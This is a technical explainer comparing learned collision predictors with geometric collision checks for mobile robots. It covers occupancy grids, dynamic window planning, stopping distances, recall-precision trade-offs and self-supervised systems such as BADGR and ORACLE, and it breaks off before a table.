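# Learned collision prediction and geometric planning for mobile robots: which is more reliable, where, and why

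## What are the two ways of telling whether a robot will hit something?

As a mobile robot drives, walks or flies, its software must predict many times a second whether the next motion will end in a collision. There are two main ways to do this. A geometric check moves the outline of the robot's body along the planned path, inside a map or a range scan, and tests whether it would overlap anything marked as an obstacle. A learned collision predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability of a collision from sensor data and a short series of planned commands. Engineers train it on examples of earlier motions, some of which ended in collisions.

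A wheeled robot in a corridor faces an open doorway. Its software first lists the motions the robot could make. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the navigation software for the Robot Operating System (ROS), gives an example with five forward speeds and nine turning speeds, which makes 45 combinations. If the robot holds one combination for a moment, it travels along a circular arc. Some of the 45 arcs lead through the doorway, some clip the frame, and the rest end at the wall. Each arc is a candidate action sequence, a short series of speed and steering commands that the robot could carry out. The software scores every arc for progress and danger, sends the command for the best-scoring arc to the wheels, and repeats the process.

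The two methods differ only in how they produce the danger score, so the software can list, score and choose arcs in the same way with either. With a geometric check, the software slides the robot's footprint along an arc through a grid of small cells, typically 5 cm across, and rejects the arc if the footprint touches an occupied cell. With a learned predictor, it feeds the current camera image and the arc's commands to a network, which might return a danger score of 0.03 for the arc through the middle of the doorway and 0.9 for the one into the door frame.

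The two methods can disagree. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) shows the candidate paths of a small outdoor robot, coloured by whether the method in use predicted a collision. When a few strands of tall grass stood ahead, the check based on laser ranging marked the paths to the left and straight ahead as collisions. The network, trained on the robot's own earlier drives, marked the same paths as passable. Using the network, the robot drove over the grass and reached its goal 1.5 times as fast as with the laser-based check.

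### The parts of a navigation system

Both ways of predicting a collision start with sensor data. An ordinary camera records colour and brightness but not distance. A depth camera adds a distance for each pixel, but *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) notes that it often leaves gaps when it faces a reflective surface. LiDAR measures distance accurately with laser light, but its weight and power consumption are a problem on small drones. Cheaper LiDAR sensors scan a single horizontal plane, which is enough for walls and pillars but not for stairs or ramps, because these look like walls in a flat scan.

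The robot also needs an estimate of its own position, and many robots keep two, which Macenski and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement. Adding up wheel rotations gives a smooth estimate that drifts further from the truth the longer the robot drives. A localisation program estimates the robot's position on a map, and this estimate doesn't drift but can jump. Software that steers from moment to moment uses the smooth estimate, while software that plans routes uses the map-based one. Position errors matter for collision checking because they carry over into any map assembled from many measurements. A network that works from the current image can work without a position estimate. The drone that Nguyen and colleagues built had no map or position estimate, only its orientation and speeds, a depth image, and a compass direction to head for.

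That direction came from a global planner, the program that picks a route to the destination, such as "down the corridor, through the second door". A local planner then picks the next motion along the route. (In the documentation of Nav2, the main open-source navigation package for ROS, the local planner is called the controller.) The local planner chooses among the 45 arcs at the doorway, and nearly all the comparisons between learned and geometric methods concern local planning.

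Some planners check far more than forty-five candidates. Macenski and colleagues recommend 1,000 candidates at 50 decisions a second, or 2,000 at 30, for a newer Nav2 planner that varies the commands along each path instead of holding them constant. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network on board a four-legged robot that evaluated 2,048 candidates seven times a second, each reaching five seconds ahead. At those rates, even a very good check will make frequent mistakes.

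### Missed collisions and false alarms

A check can pass a motion that would hit something, which is a missed collision, or flag a motion that would have been safe, which is a false alarm. (Statisticians call them a false negative and a false positive.) Suppose that 20 of the 45 arcs at the doorway would really hit the frame or the wall, and that a check sorts them like this:

| | Would hit something | Would be safe | Total |
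|---|---|---|---|
| **Check flags the arc** | 18 | 4 false alarms | 22 |
| **Check passes the arc** | 2 missed collisions | 21 | 23 |
| **Total** | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Recall is the share of real collisions that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%; the other two are missed. Precision is the share of flagged motions that would have collided, here 18 of 22, or 82%; the other four are false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor measure when collisions are rare, because a check that passed every motion would still score well. Roth and colleagues tested their network on simulated flat ground, where the few failures probably came from glitches in the simulator. The network's accuracy was 98.3%, but its recall, the share of failures it caught, was 9.8%.

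Designers can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. A learned predictor returns a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a motion counts as dangerous, and a lower threshold catches more collisions but raises more false alarms. (Whether a stated 10% really means one collision in ten is a separate question, called calibration.) Designers can also raise recall through training. Nguyen and colleagues gave collisions extra weight in training to raise recall and make the drone behave more safely, and reached a recall of 97.4% with a precision of 98.3% on simulated data held back from training.

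The trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms is clearer in Roth and colleagues' comparison of two networks in simulated scenes of walls, pillars and mazes. Their own network, which uses the shape of the surrounding ground, had a precision of 93.4% and a recall of 86.6%. An earlier design that uses a flat LiDAR scan, retrained on the same data, had a precision of 80.6% and a recall of 92.7%. By recall alone, the earlier network is safer, because it missed about 7 of every 100 real collisions while the newer one missed about 13. But about 19 of every 100 alarms from the earlier network were false, compared with about 7 from the newer one.

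It was not the better one to drive with. When Roth and colleagues let each network steer a planner through such scenes, the newer one brought the robot to its goal in 88% of runs and the more cautious one in 78%. The cautious planner's successful routes averaged 10 metres against 4.3, because the robot kept circling around obstacles, and often it never arrived. (For this test they had trained the cautious network on simpler scenes only, so it is not quite the same network as in the previous comparison.)

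The two errors therefore have different consequences. A missed collision can end in an impact that damages the robot or property, or injures a person. A false alarm can delay the robot, depending on what other paths are available. If the check wrongly flags one arc through the doorway but passes the arc beside it, the robot loses nothing. If it flags every arc through the doorway, the robot has to find another way or stop. Kahn and colleagues observed this in a field. Surrounded by tall grass, the LiDAR-based robot turned a full circle in search of a gap, found none, and classified itself as trapped. A similar failure, common in dense crowds, is called the freezing robot problem. A planner that guards against everything people might do finds no forward motion it can accept.

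Such failures are common enough that standard software includes remedies. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes recovery behaviours for a map full of "fake obstacles" and for a stuck robot. The robot can clear the map, back up, spin or, if those fail, call a human operator. An impact has no equivalent remedy, so most designers accept many false alarms to avoid one missed collision. The right balance depends on the job, because a few bumps are acceptable from a slow, light robot in an empty field but not from a heavy one in a hospital corridor.

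Recall and precision do not translate directly into crashes per kilometre. The robot follows only one of its candidate motions, and only for a fraction of a second before deciding again, so it can often correct a mistake in time. But a planner gives higher scores to motions that make progress and look safe, so it may choose one that heads straight at an obstacle the check has missed. Two missed collisions among 45 arcs may be harmless, or they may be the two arcs that score best. Roth and colleagues guard against this by adding the predicted risk of neighbouring paths to each path's score, so that a single wrong prediction in a dangerous region does not determine the choice.

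### From pure geometry to a learned policy

Few robots use only geometry or only learning. Designers can put a network at several points between the sensor and the wheels, and the effect of its errors depends on where it is. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a network that supplies a cost, such as a preference for smoother ground, may only make the robot inefficient when it errs, but a network that supplies a prediction or a safety constraint can make an unsafe motion look feasible.

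The geometric method builds a map from LiDAR data and checks each candidate motion against it for collisions. This is the established industrial design. More than 300 companies use Nav2, which is built around such maps. Developers can still add learning to this design through a map layer that holds the output of an object-recognition network.

If a robot has one ordinary camera instead of LiDAR, a network has to estimate how far away each point in the image is. This is called single-camera depth estimation, and the software builds a map from the estimates. The collision check is still geometric, but errors in the estimates affect its results. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) points out that these errors change with the viewing angle and the light. The robot can allow for them by staying farther from obstacles. *CARE*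 (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of this type, MonoNav, which often failed to complete its task because it was so cautious.

Other methods still measure geometry but use a network to interpret it. Roth and colleagues' network takes a height map (a grid that stores the height of the ground or obstacle in each cell), the recent motion of the robot's body, and a candidate action sequence. It predicts where the robot will end up and how likely it is to fail on the way. *Less Is More* (2026) instead uses a network to turn the height map into a map of how easily the particular robot could cross each cell, and an ordinary planner scores candidates using that second map.

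Other designs do not use a map. The drone of Nguyen and colleagues predicts collision probabilities directly from a depth image and a candidate path. Sharma and colleagues estimate depth in each of a sequence of ordinary images, then use a network to predict the robot's smallest clearance along the candidate path and the uncertainty of that prediction. Because the network uses several past images, it can account for an obstacle that has left the camera's view, as a map can.

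Kahn and colleagues' system is close to fully learned. Its network takes a raw camera image and a candidate action sequence as input, but no distances. Training still relied on range sensing in urban areas, where the robot's LiDAR readings determined which examples counted as collisions.

A learned navigation policy is a network that outputs a path or a motion command directly, without scoring candidates for collision. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, three widely used policies of this kind, turn camera images into short paths. Any caution they have comes from the drives they learned to imitate. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark of policies that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, tested whether a policy is less confident when it is about to hit something. It used AUROC, the chance that a warning signal ranks a randomly chosen risky decision above a randomly chosen safe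 one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Signals from the policies' own outputs scored between 0.301 and 0.673, and several fell below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank safe decisions as riskier than risky ones. Taking the policy's next choice instead would not help much either, because at most 4% of risky decisions had a geometrically safe alternative that the policy rated nearly as highly.

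Researchers are therefore interested in mixed designs that add a geometric guard, a separate distance-based check that can veto or alter the policy's commands. Kim and colleagues turn the policy's path away from nearby obstacles, using depth estimated from the same camera. In *SemGeoNav* (2026), the policy proposes several paths, and a geometric module uses a depth image to refine and rank them.

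Many published comparisons involve systems in the middle of this range, so their headline results can mislead a reader who expects a comparison between a LiDAR map and a network. Sharma and colleagues report collisions in 4% of corridor trials for their system and 50% for FlowNav, a learned policy, but both systems use the same depth-estimation network and neither uses a LiDAR map. Roth and colleagues compare their height-map network with a network that reads a LiDAR scan and with hand-written rules applied to a height map, so all three methods start from measured geometry. The trial by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to comparing the two ends of the range, a camera with a network and a laser with a geometric method, but the geometric system had only a 2D scan. They concede that a sufficiently sharp 3D LiDAR could in principle have picked out the paved paths that their network learned to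 prefer.

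## How does a geometric check decide that a path is free?

In a geometric check, the robot repeats the same steps many times a second. It measures distances, updates a map, enlarges the obstacles on the map by the size of its body, simulates each candidate motion, rejects the unsafe ones, and picks the best one left. Researchers worked out most of these steps between 1984 and 1997, and current robots still use them.

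### From range readings to a map

If a laser beam returns from 3 m away, there is probably a surface at 3 m and nothing nearer along that line. The reading gives no information about the space behind the surface. Moravec and Elfes (1984), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, combined such evidence in a grid. Their robot carried a ring of 24 sonar sensors, each covering a 30-degree cone, so a single echo could have come from anywhere along a wide arc. The program narrowed each arc by ruling out the parts that other readings showed to be empty. From a few hundred readings, it mapped about 93 square metres and located objects to within 30 cm.

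Moravec and Elfes gave each cell two scores, one for being empty and one for being occupied. *Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013), an overview written around 1990, uses a single probability that the cell is occupied, which starts at 0.5 and is updated with each reading by Bayes' theorem. With a perfect sensor, one reading would set the cells in front of the surface to 0 and the cell at the surface to 1, and leave the cells behind it at 0.5. Real sensors make errors, so each reading moves the probability only part of the way toward 0 or 1. Elfes also treats every cell as independent of its neighbours, because a program could not evaluate every possible map, and even a grid of 10 by 10 cells has about 10^30 possible maps.

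Most software does this sum in log-odds, which turn the multiplications of Bayes' theorem into additions. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, an open-source 3D mapping library, store for each cell the number

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. A cell at 0.5 has L = 0, and a positive L means that the cell is more likely occupied than empty. When a new reading arrives, the program adds that reading's own log-odds:

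new L = old L + L of the reading

A reading is a hit for the cell where the beam ends and a miss for every cell the beam passes through. A miss here is evidence of free space, not a missed collision. Hornung and colleagues give a hit a probability of 0.7, which adds 0.85 to L, and a miss a probability of 0.4, which subtracts about 0.4, so one hit slightly outweighs two misses.

| Readings of one cell | L | Probability of an obstacle |
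|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One hit | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Three hits | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| Three hits, then six misses | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Three hits, then seven misses | −0.30 | 0.43 |

If someone leaves a box in the doorway long enough for three hits and then takes it away, the cell counts as occupied until the seventh miss.

Simply adding up L makes the map slow to register changes. After 100 scans of an empty doorway, L has fallen to about −40, and it takes 48 hits to bring it back above zero. With a scanner that sweeps ten times a second, the map would show the doorway as free for almost five seconds after someone stopped in it. Hornung and colleagues therefore keep L between −2 and 3.5. Three hits are then enough to mark a long-empty cell as occupied, and nine misses to clear a long-occupied one.

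Requiring even three hits can make the map miss a moving object. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s advances 14 cm between scans, or nearly three 5 cm cells. Each cell may receive only one hit, in which case none crosses the threshold. Hornung and colleagues chose their numbers for mostly static places. Designers who expect people can let a single hit mark a cell as occupied, or also test motions against the latest raw scan. In a 2026 contest for small wheeled robots, described by Xiao, Xu and colleagues in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, the winning team's local planner worked directly from the scan.

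Real obstacles can also disappear from the grid through rounding. When a laser sweeps along a flat surface at a shallow angle, a beam on its way to a distant cell passes through nearer cells that contain the same surface. These crossings count as misses and erase the earlier hits. Hornung and colleagues found that this left holes in floors and walls, and fixed it by letting a hit override any miss from the same sweep.

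Errors in the robot's estimated position carry over into the map. To allow for them, Elfes's program blurs the existing map by the uncertainty of each movement before adding new readings. The map therefore stays sharp close to the robot and becomes more blurred in places the robot left long ago.

### Making room for the robot's body

The overlap test is much simpler if the software treats the robot as a point and adds the robot's radius to every obstacle. This works for a round robot because its centre stays outside the enlarged obstacle exactly when its edge stays outside the real one. Ulrich and Borenstein (1998), in *VFH+*, used this method for a wheeled guide for blind people and added a safety distance to the radius. With a radius of 0.3 m and a safety distance of 0.1 m, a doorway 0.9 m wide shrinks to a gap of 0.1 m, or two cells of a 5 cm grid.

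Ulrich and Borenstein measure the radius to the furthest point of the robot's outline, which suits robots that are roughly round. A rectangular robot 0.8 m long and 0.5 m wide has a radius of 0.47 m by that measure. The check would therefore treat the 0.9 m doorway as blocked, although the robot fits through with 20 cm to spare on each side. To avoid such false alarms, the software has to account for the robot's heading, which takes more computing time. It can either enlarge obstacles differently for each heading or place the true outline on the map at every position along the path.

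A planner can do much of the overlap test in advance by computing a distance field, a grid in which each cell holds the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the robot's radius plus safety distance is 0.4 m, its centre may be in any cell with a value above 0.4, so the test becomes a single lookup. In a signed distance field, cells inside an obstacle hold negative values that give their depth. A planner can also use the field to find a better path, since the values rise away from obstacles. Xiao and colleagues describe a team that computed a signed distance field on its grid map and used it to shift points on the planned route into more open space. ROS Index's *octomap repository*, updated in August 2026, lists a distance-field package alongside the OctoMap library.

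### Simulating the motions and choosing one

The dynamic window approach takes the robot's limited acceleration into account. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, search among pairs of a forward speed and a turning speed. They keep only the pairs that the motors can reach within the next short interval, and this set is the "window". The software can simulate each pair's arc in small time steps. At each step it moves the robot forward by speed times time and turns it by turning speed times time. The distance along the arc to the first overlap with an obstacle gives the free distance. A pair is admissible if the robot could still stop within that distance, which av2's *Dynamic Window Approach*, the documentation of a small software project, writes as

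v ≤ √(2 × free distance × braking deceleration)

Suppose the robot approaches the doorway at 0.6 m/s and can speed up or brake at 0.5 m/s². Within 0.2 seconds it can reach any speed from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. On an arc that meets the door frame after 0.4 m, the robot can stop in time from at most 0.63 m/s, so the check rejects faster commands. On an arc that meets the frame after 0.2 m, the limit is 0.45 m/s. The robot can't slow down that much in one interval, so the check rejects the whole arc. An arc that ends at a wall can remain admissible, because the robot will choose a new command long before it reaches the wall.

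The software then scores the remaining pairs on progress towards the goal, clearance and speed. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) report in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* that the method safely controlled their robot RHINO at up to 95 cm/s in places with people and moving objects.

Another family of methods looks for open directions instead of testing arcs. Borenstein and Koren (1991) developed the one in *The Vector Field Histogram* after their earlier method had trouble with doorways. In the earlier method, every obstacle pushed the robot away with an imaginary force, and the forces from the two sides of a door frame sometimes combined to keep the robot out. The newer method divides the surroundings into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and adds up the evidence for obstacles in each, giving more weight to nearby grid cells and to cells with repeated readings. It treats sectors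 with totals below a threshold as open and steers the robot through the middle of a narrow opening.

That threshold produces the same trade-off as the threshold on a network's output. Borenstein and Koren warn that if it is far too high, the robot heads straight for an obstacle and may react too late at high speed. If it is far too low, the robot will not enter narrow passages. Between these extremes, changing the threshold by a factor of three or four only alters the width of the openings.

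The original method assumed that a robot could change direction instantly, so the method could steer a moving robot into an obstacle beside it. Ulrich and Borenstein corrected this by marking a direction as blocked if the robot could reach it only along an arc through an enlarged obstacle. If all directions are blocked, the program tries again with the wider choice of turns available at a lower speed. If that also fails, the robot stops.

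A robot can also collide while choosing between safe motions. Ulrich and Borenstein found that a robot facing a single object could waver between passing on the left and passing on the right until it hit the object, so they added a penalty for departing from the previous choice. Avoiding collisions does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, describe an extended version of the dynamic window approach as "safe by construction" but note that one can construct cases in which the robot never arrives.

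### Stopping in time

A robot can be clear of every obstacle and still be unable to avoid hitting one, and for this reason Derajić argues that safe navigation takes more than an overlap test. Whether the robot can stop depends on its speed v, the delay t between a measurement and the start of braking, and the braking deceleration a. During the delay the robot keeps its speed and covers v × t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a):

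stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the robot travels 0.40 m during the delay and 1.33 m while braking, so it needs about 1.73 m to stop. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.20 m and 0.33 m, so it needs about 0.53 m. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance here because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The speed limit in the dynamic window formula accounts only for braking distance. With 1.73 m of free space, it would permit 2.28 m/s. If the robot has a delay of 0.2 seconds before it brakes, it will still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Software that uses the formula has to subtract the distance covered during the delay from the free space before calculating the limit.

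The sensor's range, measured from the front of the robot, must be at least the stopping distance. At 2 m/s the robot stops in 1.73 m, so a sensor with a range of 2 m leaves 27 cm to spare. But the delay before braking also includes the time the map takes to register the obstacle. If a cell needs three hits to be marked as occupied and the scanner sweeps ten times a second, the second and third hits add 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels another 0.4 m. Its stopping distance is then 2.13 m, so it will hit an obstacle that the sensor first detected at 2 m.

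Borenstein and Koren's robot had a top speed of 0.78 m/s and sonar with a range of 2 m. At top speed, and with the same assumed braking, it could have stopped within about a third of a metre of first detecting an obstacle. Borenstein and Koren nevertheless say that the sonar's sampling rate limited the robot's speed, as a full round of readings took 160 milliseconds. The robot detected poles half an inch thick, but not reliably at top speed, probably because the sonar took too few readings of each pole before the robot reached it.

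### Space that no sensor has covered

From the corridor, the robot's laser reaches only part of the room beyond the doorway because the door frame hides the rest. The software must treat the hidden part as either free or blocked. The grids of Elfes and of Hornung and colleagues distinguish cells without a reading from empty ones, so the designer can choose how to treat the unread cells. Borenstein and Koren's grid stores a zero wherever no reading has indicated an obstacle, and the planner treats all such cells as free.

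A robot that treats unseen space as free can set off at once and take corners at speed, but it may run into something hidden there. Treating unseen space as blocked prevents those collisions by keeping the robot out of any place a sensor has not yet covered, but it also causes many false alarms. The robots in the contest that Xiao and colleagues describe had a LiDAR with a 270-degree field of view, which left a quarter of the surroundings uncovered. Such a robot could reverse only over ground recorded in its earlier scans. Hornung and colleagues say that a robot must avoid unmapped areas because it can plan collision-free paths only through space it has measured and found free.

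One compromise is for the global planner to treat unseen space as free and the local planner to treat it as blocked. The global planner can then propose a route through a room that the robot has never entered, while the local planner limits the robot to a speed from which it can stop before the first unseen cell. In the earlier example, that limit is 1 m/s if 0.53 m of the path around a corner is known to be free. The robot loses a few seconds at each blind corner, but it can speed up again as new scans show that more of the path is free.

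Deciding that a path is free requires a map that records free space, and not all maps do. Hornung and colleagues point out that maps made only of measured points or surfaces cannot distinguish free space from unseen space. *Efficient Octree-Based Volumetric SLAM* uses occupancy mapping for the same reason, as an alternative to a common kind of distance field that describes only the space near surfaces.

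### What the check guarantees

The robot starts in a state from which it can brake to a stop within space known to be free. It accepts a new command only if it could still stop within that space after following the command for one interval. If no command passes this test, it brakes along the path it checked before. The robot therefore always has a safe way to stop and will not drive into anything, provided that the map, the position estimate, the motion model and the assumption about moving objects are all correct.

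| Assumption | What has to be true | What the robot can monitor while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Map** | Every object that the robot could touch is on the map, at its full size. | Partly. Software can detect a dead sensor, outdated readings, or two sensors that disagree. It cannot detect an object that none of the sensors registers. |
| **Position estimate** | The robot is where the software places it, within the safety distance. | Mostly. A new scan that fits the map badly indicates an error, but in a long, uniform corridor a wrong position can fit well. |
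| **Motion model** | The robot follows the simulated arc, reacts within the assumed delay and brakes at least as hard as assumed. | Mostly. Software can compare commanded and measured speeds and time every cycle. Poor grip may not show until the robot brakes. |
| **Moving things** | Nothing moves into the robot's path faster than the designer assumed. | Partly. Software can measure the speed of people in view, but not what they will do next or who is behind the door. |

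The last assumption is the most restrictive. The basic check treats everything on the map as fixed, and Dobrevski and Skočaj note in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach* that the dynamic window approach does not address moving obstacles. RHINO's drives among people show that frequent replanning can work well in practice, but the guarantee still covers only fixed obstacles.

A designer can extend the geometric check to moving people by assuming a top speed for them. A robot travelling at 1 m/s takes 0.87 seconds to stop, during which a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.21 m. The robot has to start reacting when the person is 1.75 m away, compared with 0.53 m for a wall. At 2 m/s, it needs 3.88 m for a person and 1.73 m for a wall. This guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if the two touch, because the person can keep walking.

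Dobrevski and Skočaj write that learned methods "cannot guarantee collision-free trajectories for unseen inputs". The geometric guarantee also fails when its conditions are not met, but an engineer can write those conditions down, test them separately and monitor some of them on the robot. The oldest of these monitors checks the robot's position. In 1984 Moravec and Elfes computed a score for how well two maps fit together, which rose where occupied cells coincided and fell where an occupied cell lay on an empty one. A robot can slow down when such a score drops. No monitor catches every error in the map, because a laser beam that passes through a glass door to the wall behind it returns the same reading as a beam through an open doorway.

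## How does a network learn to predict collisions from images and actions?

A camera image can reveal a glass door that a laser scan misses, because it shows the handle, the frame and reflections in the pane. A learned collision predictor can use these clues without hand-written rules if its training data include enough collisions with glass doors. Each training example contains the sensor data from one moment, the commands the robot carried out over the next few seconds, and a label that records whether it hit anything. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the label from the sensor data and the commands.

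Suppose the robot at the doorway drove an arc that ended in the door frame. The usual measure of the network's error on this example is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(p) if the robot hit something

loss = −ln(1 − p) if it did not

where p is the predicted probability of a collision. If the network gave this arc 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gave 0.03, the loss is 3.5. After each batch of examples, the training program changes the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. When three out of ten very similar arcs hit the frame, the loss is lowest at p = 0.3, which is why the output can serve as a probability at all.

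### The first self-taught predictors

In 2017 two teams let robots collect and label such examples with little human help, an approach called self-supervised learning. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a small drone with a protective hull in 20 indoor spaces and let it crash 11,500 times in 40 hours. The drone flew straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered an impact, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. A program labelled images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and ignored the ones in between.

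That network received only images, not planned commands. To choose a direction, the software ran the network on the whole image and then on the left and right parts separately, and turned the drone towards the side with the better score.

*Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes GCG, a method that predicts collisions from both images and planned commands. GCG steered a toy-sized car through a university corridor with tight turns and glass walls. The network took the last four grayscale images and 12 planned steering commands, which covered the next 3.6 m, and predicted the probability that the car would have crashed by each step. The software compared random command sequences and used the one with the lowest total predicted crash probability. The car detected crashes with a motion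 sensor and a wheel encoder, then backed away. A person had to help only when it flipped over, about every half hour.

Reinforcement learning, the standard way of learning from trial and error, would have trained the network to predict a single number, in this case the distance that the car would travel before crashing. In simulation, Kahn and colleagues found that predicting collisions step by step took less data and produced better driving. Their explanation is that a single total gives the network one correction per example, whereas separate predictions give it one for every step and so also show when the crash happened. Cross-entropy also worked better than squared error. (For a confident mistake, squared error never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.)

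After four hours of training, the real car travelled an average of 52 m between crashes, or about 44 seconds at 1.2 m/s. Both 2017 systems are now outdated, but later predictors kept the automatic labels and the step-by-step probabilities.

### BADGR, from random driving to a chosen path

The outdoor robot that drove over tall grass in the first example of disagreement used a 2020 system called BADGR. Newer designs have replaced most of its parts, but it illustrates every stage from collecting data to choosing a path.

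Kahn and colleagues first had the robot drive at random for 42 hours. If each command were chosen independently, left and right turns would cancel out and the robot would mostly drive straight, so the program kept each random command close to the previous one. This made the robot drive in long, wandering curves. After a collision, it backed up and turned. The network can learn from any kind of driving, so all the data remained useful as the network improved.

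A second program then labelled each moment in the recordings with whether the robot was in a collision, whether the ground was bumpy, and where the robot was. This gave about 720,000 data points without any labelling by hand.

Convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, reduce the current camera image to a list of numbers. That list becomes the starting memory of a recurrent network, which processes the planned commands one at a time and updates its memory at each step. After each command, the network outputs a collision probability, a bumpiness probability and a position. This suits a planner that compares many candidate command sequences, because the software can process the image once and run only the recurrent part for each sequence. The training loss adds up the errors for all three outputs at all steps, using cross-entropy for the two probabilities and squared error for the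 position.

To choose each command, the software makes many random variations of the command sequence it chose a moment earlier. The network predicts the outcome of each variation, and the software gives each a reward. The software then averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high rewards, sends the first command of the average to the wheels, and repeats the process. The network does not predict the outcome of the average itself, which can lead into a pillar if the good paths pass on both sides of it.

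The reward is the negative of a penalty added up over the steps. Without the term for bumpiness, which has the same form as the term for the goal, the penalty for one step is

penalty = c + α × [(1 − c) × g + c]

where c is the predicted collision probability, g is the angle between the robot's direction and the goal as a fraction of 180 degrees, and α is a weight that the user chooses. If c is 1, both terms take their maximum value, so a path that is certain to crash gains nothing by pointing at the goal. Kahn and colleagues designed the formula this way so that collisions would always dominate.

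Collision predictions dominate the choice of path only when the network is nearly certain. With α = 0.5, a path straight towards the goal with a predicted collision probability of c = 0.9 has a penalty of 1.35. A detour that heads 90 degrees away from the goal with c = 0.03 has a penalty of 0.29, so the software picks the detour. But if the straight path has c = 0.12, its penalty is 0.18, and the software picks it even though a collision is four times as likely as on the detour.

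### What the labels measured

In urban areas, BADGR's software recorded a collision whenever the LiDAR measured an obstacle close by, even if the robot touched nothing, because Kahn and colleagues wanted to avoid damaging property. This rule applied to 34 of the 42 hours of driving. For most of its training, the network was therefore learning to predict from a camera image the result of a simple geometric check a few seconds later. Such labels cannot teach it to avoid objects that the LiDAR misses, such as a glass pane or a table top above the scanning plane, unless those objects look like something the LiDAR does detect.

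Off-road, the same rule would have counted grass as an obstacle, so the software used the motion sensor instead. The software recorded a collision when the robot's acceleration and rotation suddenly dropped, which indicated that something had stopped it. Grass the robot could drive through therefore counted as free. The network's advantage over the LiDAR in tall grass comes largely from these eight hours of driving, in which the labels came from physical contact.

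A person can also supply the labels. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used a network much like BADGR's, but someone walked behind the robot with a remote control and took over whenever it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to. The network learned to predict these interventions. In 17.4 km of driving on sidewalks, the person intervened 1,926 times, about once every 9 m. These labels cover dangers that no distance sensor registers, such as an empty street, which is free space in a LiDAR scan. But the output is the probability that this person would intervene, and a nervous supervisor would produce different labels from a relaxed one. In an earlier drone experiment, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) also counted each intervention by the pilot as a collision, to protect the drone.

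Although a person intervened once every 9 m, only about 6% of LaND's data points recorded an intervention. Kahn and colleagues therefore built each training batch so that half its sequences ended in one. When an intervention cut a sequence short, for example after the third command, the training program filled in the remaining commands at random and labelled them all as failures, on the assumption that nothing the robot did afterwards could undo the failure. Without this step, the network would have had few examples of what the camera records just before a failure.

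LaND used the same planner as BADGR and evaluated 8,192 variations at each decision. If two variations differed by 0.1 in total predicted risk, the planner's settings gave the lower-risk one about 148 times as much weight, so the average depended mostly on the few variations with the lowest predicted risk.

### Simulated crashes and a depth image

A robot can crash in simulation without being damaged. Nguyen and colleagues trained ORACLE, the predictor for their small drone, entirely on simulated flights and collected about 1.5 million data points, twice as many as BADGR had. They varied the position, type, size and density of the obstacles, and doubled the data by adding a mirror image of each example with the turns reversed.

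ORACLE's network takes a depth image instead of a colour image, so the camera supplies the distances and the network only has to predict whether a planned motion will lead to a collision. It also takes the drone's current forward speed and turning rate, because they affect the path that a command produces. As in BADGR and LaND, a recurrent network then processes the planned commands and returns a collision probability for each step.

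The drone chooses among 64 candidate action sequences of 18 steps each. Each sequence keeps a constant speed and steering angle and stays within the camera's field of view, so the drone never plans to fly into space it cannot see. A complete decision takes 47 milliseconds, including 20 for cleaning up the depth image. Real depth images have gaps and noise that simulated ones lack, and the cleaning makes the two more alike. To handle the gaps that remain, Nguyen and colleagues built simulated obstacles with holes that were too small for the drone or barely large enough. The network learned to avoid narrow openings, whether they are real or caused by missing data.

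The extra weight on collisions in training, which raised ORACLE's recall, also changes what the output means. If a fraction q of similar motions ends in a collision and each collision counts w times in the loss, the loss is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and w = 3, a perfectly trained network would predict a 25% chance of collision for motions that collide 10% of the time. Filling half of each batch with failures, as in LaND, has a similar effect. The overestimate does no harm if the planner only ranks candidates, but it matters if someone treats the number as the actual risk of collision.

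To rank its candidates, ORACLE combines the 18 probabilities of each into one collision cost, in which early collisions count for more:

cost = p₁ + p₂e^(−λ) + p₃e^(−2λ) + … + p₁₈e^(−17λ)

Here p₁ is the collision probability at the first step, and λ sets how quickly the weights shrink. (The full version also adds an allowance for uncertainty.) The table applies the formula to two invented arcs of five steps, with λ = 0.5. Arc A passes very close to the door frame, while Arc B is clear at first but leads to a wall.

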